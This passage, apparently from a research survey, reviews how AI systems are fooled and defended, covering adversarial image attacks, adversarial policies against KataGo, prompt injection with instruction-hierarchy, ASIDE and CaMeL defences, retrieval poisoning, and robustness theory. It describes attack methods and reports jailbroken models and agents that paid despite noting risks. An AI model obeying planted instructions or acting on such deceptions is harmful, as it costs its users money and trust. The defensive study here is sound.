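| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Best on the list, 2023 | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Adversarial training works, but the best network still gets about a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 images wrong. It also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, though less than it used to. The type of network that Mądry and colleagues used could reach 95.2% on ordinary images with ordinary training and 87.3% with theirs. The 2024 network is only about a percentage point less accurate on them than the ordinary network on the list, though it is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification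 and Attenuation* (2026) calls some loss of accuracy on ordinary images a common trade-off.

There is less evidence for larger photographs. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that the computing required has limited adversarial training on large collections. Its ImageNet test halved the limit on pixel changes to 4/255 and used three attack steps instead of ten to save computing.

### Larger networks and more data

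Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays the same. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

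The formula was accurate enough to be useful. It implied that earlier networks had been too large for their data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it by about a percentage point.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 calculations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record network needed. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, so the exact number is unreliable, but a better training method would clearly help more than more computing.

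Part of the remaining 10% may be due to flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of the research team and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that their best network got wrong. People's accuracy was 25% lower on these images than on the originals. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the right category, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had changed what the picture showed.

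The researchers estimated that people would get 90.46% of all the altered images right, very close to the predicted limit for networks. The estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every image that the network got right. The attack also targeted this network, and another network would have produced a different set of invalid images. Only three people took part, all from the research team, so the close match could be a coincidence.

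The invalid images also account for only 28% of the network's errors. Without them, the network scores 79.49%, and the estimated score for people rises to 96.46%. So the usual test understates how good the network is, but a gap of 17 points remains on images that people can still recognise.

Most real deceivers use visible changes as well as faint ones. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on visible changes such as coloured patterns over the picture, image corruption and artistic versions of the same objects. They measured how often a change made a model give a wrong answer where it had previously been right. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for models trained on ten times as much data, and 13.4 points lower for models ten times larger. Larger models had usually trained on more data, so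 the two effects are hard to separate.

On that trend, lowering the average failure rate to 10% by adding data alone would take about 260 trillion images, more than 10,000 times the largest collection in the study. The quality of the data seems to matter more. The best model, DINOv2, had a failure rate of 10.3% after training on a carefully selected collection. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did slightly worse.

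### Training against a known shortcut

When developers know which misleading cue a model relies on, they can change the data so that the cue no longer helps. In the earlier example of 1,000 online shops, treating an amateurish layout as the sign of a fake shop is right for 950 shops and wrong for 50. Developers could add more exceptions, such as fake shops with professional designs, until the layout is uninformative.

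Another method is to reweight the examples. If each of the 50 exceptions counts 19 times, together they count as much as the other 950 shops, and judging by layout is right only half the time in the weighted data. Checking the web address is still always right, so the reweighting strongly favours this check. But a large network might memorise the 50 exceptions instead, as the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments apparently did.

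Counterfactual examples make memorising harder. To make one, a developer copies a shop's page, changes only the layout and keeps the label. Geirhos and colleagues did something similar when they repainted photographs to make a network rely more on shape.

All three methods require someone to identify the cue first. Amazon's hiring tool showed how hard this can be, since even the name of a women's college could reveal an applicant's gender. A fraudster will also look for cues that the developer didn't think of.

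Zimmerli and colleagues tested how far such training carries over to new patterns. They covered half the training photographs of three networks with semi-transparent geometric patterns in one or two colour schemes. The networks then became more accurate on photographs covered by patterns of a different shape, but not on those covered by patterns in new colours. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every pattern strength, although they saw only 25 photographs at each strength and chose among ten categories.

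This is indirect evidence about shortcuts, because a pattern that hides part of an object differs from a cue that points to the wrong answer. Still, it suggests that the benefit extends to close variations of what the network was trained on, but may not reach nearly as far as it would in a person. A scam detector trained on many layouts might handle a new layout but still misclassify a scam that displays a fake trust badge.

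### New weaknesses in Go

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups they surround. Go programs should be easier to defend than systems that handle photographs or web pages, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and settle who has won, and the best programs play far better than people.

Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attacking program that defeated KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it got KataGo to build a ring of stones and leave it undefended until it was too late to save. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to win this way without a computer's help.

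KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the improved program never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against it. They also trained a copy of the original KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to find a new way to win.

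KataGo looks ahead before each move, and about 64 simulated positions are enough for it to play better than any person. The new attackers faced much longer searches:

| Defended program | New attack | Simulated positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
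| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The "gift" attack exploited a new kind of weakness. KataGo gave away two stones, predicting that it would win them back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture. The developer added examples of the gift attack and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues then found the larger ring that beat the May 2024 version. Switching to a different type of network didn't remove the weakness to rings either.

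The training gave some protection. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers, losing only a few percent of those games. Most of the new attackers also won less often than the original, which had won 97% of its games against KataGo without this training when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But the new attacks took relatively little computing. The gift attacker needed 6% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

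People see the different rings as variations on one trick, and beginners can easily learn to defend against it. The programs seem to have learned particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may rarely explore such positions.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result outside games, for a program that corrects errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training lowered a known attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. But a newly trained attacker found another weak point, which accounted for most of its successes.

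The attackers in Go could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position they liked, an advantage that many scammers lack. Tseng and colleagues point out that learning to resist a fixed attack took little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Faster ways to find attacks might therefore help the defence, since the program could train on many more of them. However, no Go program that withstands newly trained attackers seems to have appeared since.

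### Ranking instructions by their source

The training that most directly addresses prompt injection teaches language models whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the developer's instructions highest, then the user's, then any text from a web page or another tool. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples.

In one kind of training example, the lower-ranked instruction is legitimate. The researchers took a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, and divided its parts between the developer and the user. The model learned to produce the poem it would have written if it had received the whole request at once.

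In the other kind, the instructions conflict. The researchers trained a second model to write planted web instructions and rewarded it for misleading the first. The first model then learned to answer as if it had never seen the planted text. If it could not proceed without the lower-ranked instruction, it learned to refuse.

This is similar to balancing a dataset to discourage a shortcut. If models obey planted commands because of how the commands are phrased, training on similarly phrased commands that are sometimes right to follow and sometimes wrong should weaken the habit. The results are consistent with this. Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on attacks left out of the training, including instructions planted in tools other than the browser. Telling a model without this training about the ranking helped much less.

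The trained model also refused more harmless requests, mainly in two tests built to resemble attacks. It learned to ignore every instruction on a web page, which is a crude rule when a user wants it to follow a recipe. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks would probably still succeed. Two years later, *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reported that no published method had trained a model on more than three or four ranks of instructions, and proposed a method with five.

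Defences against known attacks can also give a false sense of security. In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences they tested by tailoring their attacks to each one. A new version of a model can also be easier to attack than the last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested attempts to make models break their safety rules, found that the attempts succeeded 5.76% of the time against one Claude model, 2.72% against the next, and 8.19% after an update. Even a low success rate may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying.

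Training a model to rank instructions by source also does little against ordinary lies. A fake shop can deceive an agent without giving it any instructions to ignore. The forged board minutes that fooled the Wall Street Journal's vending agent contained a false claim about who was in charge, and a model can apply the ranking correctly only if it knows who is speaking.

### Longer reasoning before an answer

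Developers can also let a trained model reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computing power to reason with. As the models reasoned for longer, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and some eventually almost never succeeded, although the models had no special training against them. In some important cases, extra reasoning didn't help.

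Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller models that anyone can download more robust. But when attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps may not solve this, because attackers can sometimes extract them, and a model that uses tools while it reasons gives attackers another way to attack it.

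Reasoning also seems to work better alongside robust training than in place of it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model trained on, so models that are already robust gain most. This might help explain why longer reasoning did not help most models recognise nonsense questions in Arena's tests.

Go programs benefit from extra computing in a similar way. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one attacker's win rate against KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo simulated 16 times as many positions per move. Losing more than a quarter of its games to such a weak player is still strange for a program that no person can beat in normal play.

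### Whether more training could be enough

There is a reasonable case for optimism. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74% in seven years, and people also misclassify some of the images that models still get wrong. Training reliably defeats attacks developers already know about, and ranking instructions helped against some attacks the model had never seen. Developers can also update a model as new attacks appear, whereas the Go programs faced each new attacker without learning from it. A shopping agent that can be fooled could still be worth using if it lost less money than its user would have lost alone.

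Larger models may be easier to defend through training. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models gained more from defensive training, though they were not consistently more robust without it. In the same research, extra computing currently helps attackers more than defenders of the same model, but the advantage might eventually shift to defenders as models grow.

The Go results are the best reason to doubt that this will happen automatically. KataGo already played far better than people and had many examples of the trick, but attackers still found new versions with few resources, even though Go has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Robust image networks also still disagree with people about some pictures.

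None of these trials shows how well training works against ordinary fraud. They used altered pictures, game positions and planted commands, and a scam site may contain none of these. To find out, researchers could train an agent on some kinds of fraud, such as fake shops and rental deposits, and test it on kinds left out of training, such as false invoices. They would also need to count how many honest sellers the agent refused to pay, and check whether it stopped when it noticed a problem.

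## Trials of different architectures and of added context

Better training doesn't change a model's basic design or the information it is given. Some researchers think the design has to change, because a network that learns only to tell categories apart will use the easiest difference between them. Others would keep the design and give the model the facts a person would have. Both ideas have produced good results, though mostly on tests that are much simpler than detecting a scam.

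### Classifiers that account for the whole input

The image and text classifiers described so far are mostly discriminative, which means that they learn how probable each label is for a given input, p(y | x). A generative classifier learns the reverse, p(x | y), or how probable the whole input would be if a given label were correct. It then combines this with the base rate of each label, p(y), using Bayes' rule:

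p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The label with the highest result wins. In the earlier example of online shops, half of them fake, suppose 95% of fake shops and 5% of honest ones have an amateurish layout, and 99.9% of fake shops and 0.1% of honest ones have a web address that doesn't match the company. Now suppose a fake shop has a professional layout and a mismatched address. The layout is 19 times as likely in an honest shop, but the address is 999 times as likely in a fake one. If the two cues are otherwise unrelated, the odds that the shop is fake are 999 to 19, or about 53 to 1.

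A discriminative classifier could reach the same answer, but it may never learn about the address if the layout alone is enough to classify most of its training examples. A generative classifier has to learn about both because it has to model the whole page.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three image generators into classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. For two of them, the software added noise to a picture, had the generator reconstruct it once for each category using prompts such as "a bad photo of a cat", and chose the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original. On pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin, Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, compared with 96% for people. The other two generators scored 93% and 92%. All three were much worse than people at recognising rotated pictures.

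The generative design may not deserve the credit for the shape bias. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 pixels across, which removes fine texture. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred or shrank the pictures before showing them to a large version of CLIP, which is discriminative:

| Who or what judged the pictures | Shape bias | Accuracy on distorted pictures | Overlap with people's errors |
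|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| CLIP, shrunken pictures | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

In the last column, 0 means that the model's errors overlap with people's no more than chance would predict, and 1 means that both make errors on exactly the same pictures. Blurring alone, with no further training, gave CLIP the shape bias of a person and made its errors more like people's than Imagen's were. Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring works because the human eye also loses fine detail when a picture is shown for only a fifth of a second.

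But blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy by six points, to the human level. For a scam detector, that loss would outweigh the benefit, because the only visible sign of a fake page may be one changed letter in its address.

The training objective seems to have some effect of its own. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues trained one type of network with 11 mixtures of the two objectives, keeping the architecture and data fixed. In all six comparisons with people, a network trained on a mixture was more human-like than those trained at either extreme. The comparisons covered judgments such as how glossy a surface looks, and none involved someone trying to mislead the network.

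### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this more directly in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using five datasets with known misleading cues. In one, called Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a network can classify most pictures by the background. The "hard cases" in the table are the group of examples on which a classifier did worst, except for the tissue slides, where they are images from a new hospital.

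| Task | Misleading cue | Standard training: ordinary / hard cases | Generative: ordinary / hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water or land bird | Background | 88.8% / 32.2% | 96.8% / 79.4% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 92.4% / 50.5% | 91.2% / 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | Hospital | 95.2% / 78.3% | 98.3% / 90.8% |
| Satellite images | Region and date | 51.1% / 27.5% | 62.8% / 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | Group mentioned | 90.6% / 53.3% | 79.8% / 61.4% |

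The generative classifiers did better on the hard cases in all five tasks, even though their training did not identify the misleading cue. The tissue-slide task resembles the pneumonia program's problem, and its error rate on slides from the new hospital fell by more than half.

To look for the cause, Li and colleagues also trained two networks of the same type and size on the toxic comments, one generative and one discriminative. The generative network scored 61.4% on the hard cases, compared with 35.7% for the discriminative one. They then measured how strongly the training examples were still changing each network's weights. The influence of the examples that fitted the misleading cue soon faded almost to nothing in the discriminative network, as the theory of gradient starvation predicts, but did not fade in the generative one.

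The generative classifier's advantage depends on how reliable the right cue is. When Li and colleagues made that cue noisier in artificial data, a simple generative classifier did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and hard cases. In the shop example, if the address check were right only 90% of the time, a mismatch would favour "fake" by 9 to 1, but the professional layout would favour "honest" by 19 to 1, so the classifier would call the fake shop honest. Contextual cues about fraud are often this unreliable, because honest companies sometimes use odd addresses.

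Another obstacle is that an image generator has to process a picture many times for every possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes an impractical amount of computation. On the toxic comments, the generative classifier also lost about 11 points of ordinary accuracy.

Other methods have also scored higher than 79.4% on the bird pictures. *SAGE* (2026) lists 92.9% for DFR, which retrains part of a network on data balanced so that the background is no longer informative. DFR scored only 31.6% in the trial by Li and colleagues, because they withheld the background information it needs to balance the data. The two tests may differ in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that knowing which cue is misleading can matter more than the design. Developers of a fraud detector often won't know which cue that is. Even then, a generative design isn't the only option, since another method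 listed in *SAGE* reached 88.7% without background labels.

### Teaching a network what people find similar

A network can also go wrong because it groups things differently from the way people do. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lizards. People know that a lizard has more in common with a fish than with a plant, but a standard image network represented lizards much like some plants and fruits because they share textures, colours or backgrounds.

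To correct this, the researchers started with an existing collection of human judgements, in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects. They adjusted a large image model until it made similar choices and was uncertain about the same ones. This "teacher" then judged far more new sets of three photographs than people could have, and other networks learned to reproduce its answers. After this training, the network grouped lizards with other animals.

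The researchers also collected new judgements from 473 people. On broad distinctions, the networks picked the same odd one out as most people 36% to 57% of the time before retraining and 66% to 69% of the time afterwards. Individual people agreed with the majority 62% of the time. Retraining also improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier.

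These are good results on accidental shortcuts, but nobody had altered the ImageNet-A photographs to fool a particular network. The experiments by Reznik and colleagues suggest that agreement with people and resistance to attacks do not always occur together.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their method ignores the context in which people judge similarity. This seriously limits its use for detecting fraud. A forged bank page is meant to look like the real one, so a person asked to pick the odd one out would group the two together. A fact about the forgery's origin is usually what reveals it.

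### Imitating the eye

Human vision resists small changes to a picture far better than ordinary networks do, so several researchers have tried to copy parts of it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) draws on the small eye movements that give the brain many slightly different views of an object. Its network receives four copies of each picture at different resolutions, each with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour.

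The network also combines predictions from several of its layers. An attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car may leave earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. For each category, the network sets aside the highest scores and uses a lower-ranked one, so that an error in one layer doesn't determine the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. At the time, their network was close to the best on CIFAR-10 and better than any other on CIFAR-100. When they attacked it, the changes to the picture often looked like the attack's target category, which suggested that the network had learned patterns people would recognise.

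The claim failed a closer test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) argued that the design mainly made fooling images harder to find. The random noise and the combining rule made it hard to calculate which pixel changes would increase the network's error, a problem called gradient masking, so standard attacks missed fooling images that existed within the limit.

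They therefore built an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat. On the public version of the network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell step by step:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% |
| One ordinary attack with many more steps | 54.0% |
| The same, aimed at a copy that simply averages its layers | 32.6% |
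| The same, averaging over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with further known refinements | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from about 48% to 14%. The test used only 100 pictures from each collection, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their largest networks, but neither fact plausibly explains the fall from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. By comparison, the adversarially trained network from 2017 still classifies 44% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

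Zhang and colleagues' original attack program added up the changes from several stages, so the total exceeded the permitted limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed that some changes were up to 20 times too large and maintained that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" against attacks within the limit. Zhang and colleagues fixed the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected program. The defence keeps a little robustness against it.

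A retina-inspired defence from April 2026 has a similar weakness. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the electrical links between neighbouring light-sensitive cells, which smooth out noise before the signal leaves the eye. They placed this filter in front of three standard networks and tested them on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Against an attack with many small steps, the networks were 44% to 68% accurate. Training on pictures speckled with random black and white dots raised this to 69% to 85%.

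However, the attack calculated its changes without accounting for the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter so that an attack could calculate through it, the gain disappeared. They point out that the brain sends no such signal back to the retina, and suggest that biological vision may benefit from this. But an attacker with a copy of the software can still do the calculation, so the filter protects only against attackers who don't know about it.

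Imitating how children's vision develops may help AI systems avoid shortcuts more than it helps them resist attacks. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on pictures processed to imitate a child's developing eyesight, which is blurry at first. These networks relied on shape more than an adversarially trained network did, though the comparison used only one trained copy of each.

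### World models and explicit rules

A more ambitious proposal is to use world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop. In theory, a system with a world model could detect claims that don't fit its predictions. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of videos, using its prediction error as a measure of surprise. In one standard test, the error was higher for physically impossible videos than for matching possible ones 98% of the time, though the network did considerably worse on two other collections.

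That is a real ability to detect that something is wrong, but a fake shop breaks no law of physics. To flag the shop as unusual, a system would need information about what ALDI sells and which address it uses. There seem to be no published tests of world models on lies or scams, so the case for using them there rests on analogy.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, which recognises things, with explicit rules for drawing conclusions from what it recognises. If a developer wrote the rule "do not pay if the web address doesn't belong to the company", the system would have no layout shortcut to learn at that step. But the network that supplies the facts can still learn one. In 2023, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed such errors and called them reasoning shortcuts. In their example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that confuses the two still gives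 the right answer, because both mean "stop". The error shows only when the rule changes, for instance for an ambulance that may pass a red light but must not hit anyone.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Explicit rules have worked better for controlling an agent's actions than for improving what it recognises. Two kinds of design are meant to defend against prompt injection by keeping a user's instructions separate from the documents a model reads.

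One kind of architecture marks the difference between instructions and data inside the model. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates this list by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data, so that a pair of numbers such as (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "approve" therefore has a different embedding when it comes from a CV than when the recruiter writes it. The rotation adds no weights, but the model still has to learn what the difference means.

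In tests on several families of models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, ASIDE separated instructions from data much better than the ordinary design. It also made prompt injection succeed less often, without training on attacks, and left the models about as useful as before. But the tests covered only single exchanges, in which it is clear what counts as data. This can be unclear in a long task, as when a user pastes in an email and asks the agent to follow the instructions in it. The mark also only gives the model information, which the model can ignore.

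CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts the limit outside the model. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the details, but it cannot use any tools.
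3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks rules such as "ask the user before paying an account number that came from an email".

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's contacts, the system doesn't forward them, because the program has no such step and the model that read the instruction cannot add one. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks involving email, banking and similar tools, the system completed 77% with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

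A seven-point loss is small for stopping a whole class of attacks, but the guarantee is only as good as the rules someone has to write. Users who get too many confirmation requests could start approving everything. CaMeL also can't verify that the invoice is genuine. If a fraudster has changed the account number, the second model will extract the wrong one, and the user may approve it.

### Giving a model the facts of the case

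To catch an ordinary lie like the false invoice, a system needs something to check the claim against. Added context can be background theory, such as how liars tend to talk or what scams have in common, or a fact about the case, such as the account number this supplier used last month. Giving language models passages from deception theories did not make them more accurate, but in Zscaler's test, no model accepted the fake DeBank site when it could see the real one.

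The most common way to supply facts is to have software fetch relevant documents, but this also gives a deceiver another place to put a lie. In 2024, Wei Zou and colleagues planted false texts in a collection of millions. Five texts written for a particular question produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. A search engine would be harder to manipulate than a collection an attacker can add to directly, but fraudsters already buy sponsored results.

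Checking who published a document could help protect a model from deception. Alexander Wan and colleagues tested in 2024 how language models choose between web pages that disagree. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored signs of quality that matter to people, such as scientific references. Relevance is a surface pattern that a deceptive author can easily produce. References are also easy to fake, so judging pages by them, as people do, would not be enough. Looking up a seller's address or telephone number in a source the seller doesn't control would be safer.

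Giving a system a record of past dealings has produced one of the most impressive results. In 2019, Asaf Cidon and colleagues described one that catches emails in which a fraudster poses as, say, a company's chief executive and asks for a payment. It learns from the company's past email which addresses each person normally writes from. About 98% of its alarms were correct, and it raised a false alarm on fewer than one in five million emails.

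A useful detector needs this precision because such frauds are so rare. An unfamiliar address can provide it more easily than the wording of a message, since real executives also send short, urgent requests. The researchers worked with a company that sells email security. Their method doesn't cover fraudsters who break into the executive's real account, since those messages come from the right address.

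An agent's memory is less trustworthy when it stores sentences from web pages, as *AgentCanary* and the simulated towns showed. The email system avoids this problem by recording facts such as the address a message came from, rather than what its sender claimed. Developers could have shopping agents record past sellers and payments in the same way.

A person who is unsure can also ask. In 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents instructions with important details missing. The agents did much better when they asked the user for them, but they usually didn't ask unless encouraged to, and they had trouble telling which instructions were incomplete. A fraudulent request is harder because it may be complete. The false invoice has an amount, an account number and a date, so nothing prompts the agent to ask.

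Asking the user or a known contact at the company is more useful than asking the person who may be lying, provided the agent already has a way to reach them. A scammer will confirm that a shop is genuine, and whoever supplied the forged minutes at the Wall Street Journal would probably have had a convincing explanation.

Supplying facts automatically is probably more reliable than relying on an agent to look for them, since the agents in Wu and colleagues' test never consulted another website even when they were allowed to. But facts alone would not have stopped the agents that named a specific risk and then paid anyway. A rule like CaMeL's, which holds a payment to an unfamiliar account until the user approves it, would at least have left the decision to the user.

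## Whether the failures can be removed in principle

Every remedy tried so far has left some failures, and researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove the rest. Some have tried to answer the question with mathematical proofs. These proofs concern simplified problems, so what they imply for a real system depends on how well the system fits their assumptions.

### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

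Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to one of two categories, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the other 5%.
- Each of d weak features equals η × y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

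Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature then points to the right category only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right more than 99% of the time because the noise mostly cancels out. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to turn a strong feature from +1 to −1, but it is enough to move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier that uses only the weak features will then be right less than 1% of the time.

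A cleverer classifier can't avoid the problem. Take an example of category +1 whose strong feature is correct. After the attack, it looks exactly like an unaltered example of category −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets the attacked example right only if it gets the exception wrong. Examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as exceptions, which leads to the theorem:

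robust accuracy ≤ 19 × error rate on unaltered examples

A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered examples therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

The theorem holds for every classifier, even with unlimited training data. But it assumes that the one cue the attacker cannot change is sometimes wrong, and that the attacker can make all the other cues look exactly like those of the other category. Tsipras and colleagues claim only that real data may have a similar structure. In their experiments, adversarial training made networks more accurate on unaltered handwritten digits when there were few training examples, and less accurate when there were many. That fits the theory, because a lack of data can't explain a drop in accuracy that appears as the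 data grow.

### How far apart real images are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether attackers can make one category look like another. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the closest images from different categories. The table leaves out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

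| Collection | Usual limit on an attack | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

If all categories are at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r is still closer to its own category than to any other, so a classifier that picks the nearest category will always be right. On CIFAR-10, an attacker would need to change pixel values by about 0.106 to defeat this classifier, more than three times the usual limit.

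Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of attacked new ones, so it had failed to generalise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of another method from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

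This is a good answer to the claim that these image collections force a trade-off, but it is less encouraging about what a network can learn. Two photographs of the same cat would usually also differ greatly in at least one of their 3,072 values, so a large distance between categories doesn't mean they are easy to tell apart. The ideal classifier would need access to every possible photograph of a cat, whereas a real one has only its training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that even if a robust classifier exists and ordinary classifiers learn well, it doesn't follow that a robust one can be learned.

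Lies are a harder case than photographs because an honest customer and a lying one can send the same sentence about a missing parcel, leaving no difference in the text for a system to detect. In Tsipras and colleagues' terms, the courier's record is a strong feature that the liar cannot change. The more reliable that record is, the less a system has to depend on weak features such as wording.

### How much data robustness needs

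In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a robust classifier can need many more examples than an ordinary one. In their first model, examples from two categories are scattered randomly around two opposite points in a space of d dimensions. With the amount of scatter they chose, one labelled example is usually enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate. A robust classifier needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the size of the change an attacker may make to an input. With substantially fewer, no learning method can do much better than guessing on inputs changed by the attacker.

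Resisting attacks takes more training examples than classifying ordinary inputs, for a reason similar to the one Goodfellow and colleagues gave for adversarial examples. A single example gives only a rough estimate of the right weight for each input value. On ordinary inputs, the errors in thousands of weights mostly cancel out, but an attacker can change each value so that the errors add up. More examples make the errors smaller. For the same size of attack, images with 100 times as many values would need about ten times as many examples.

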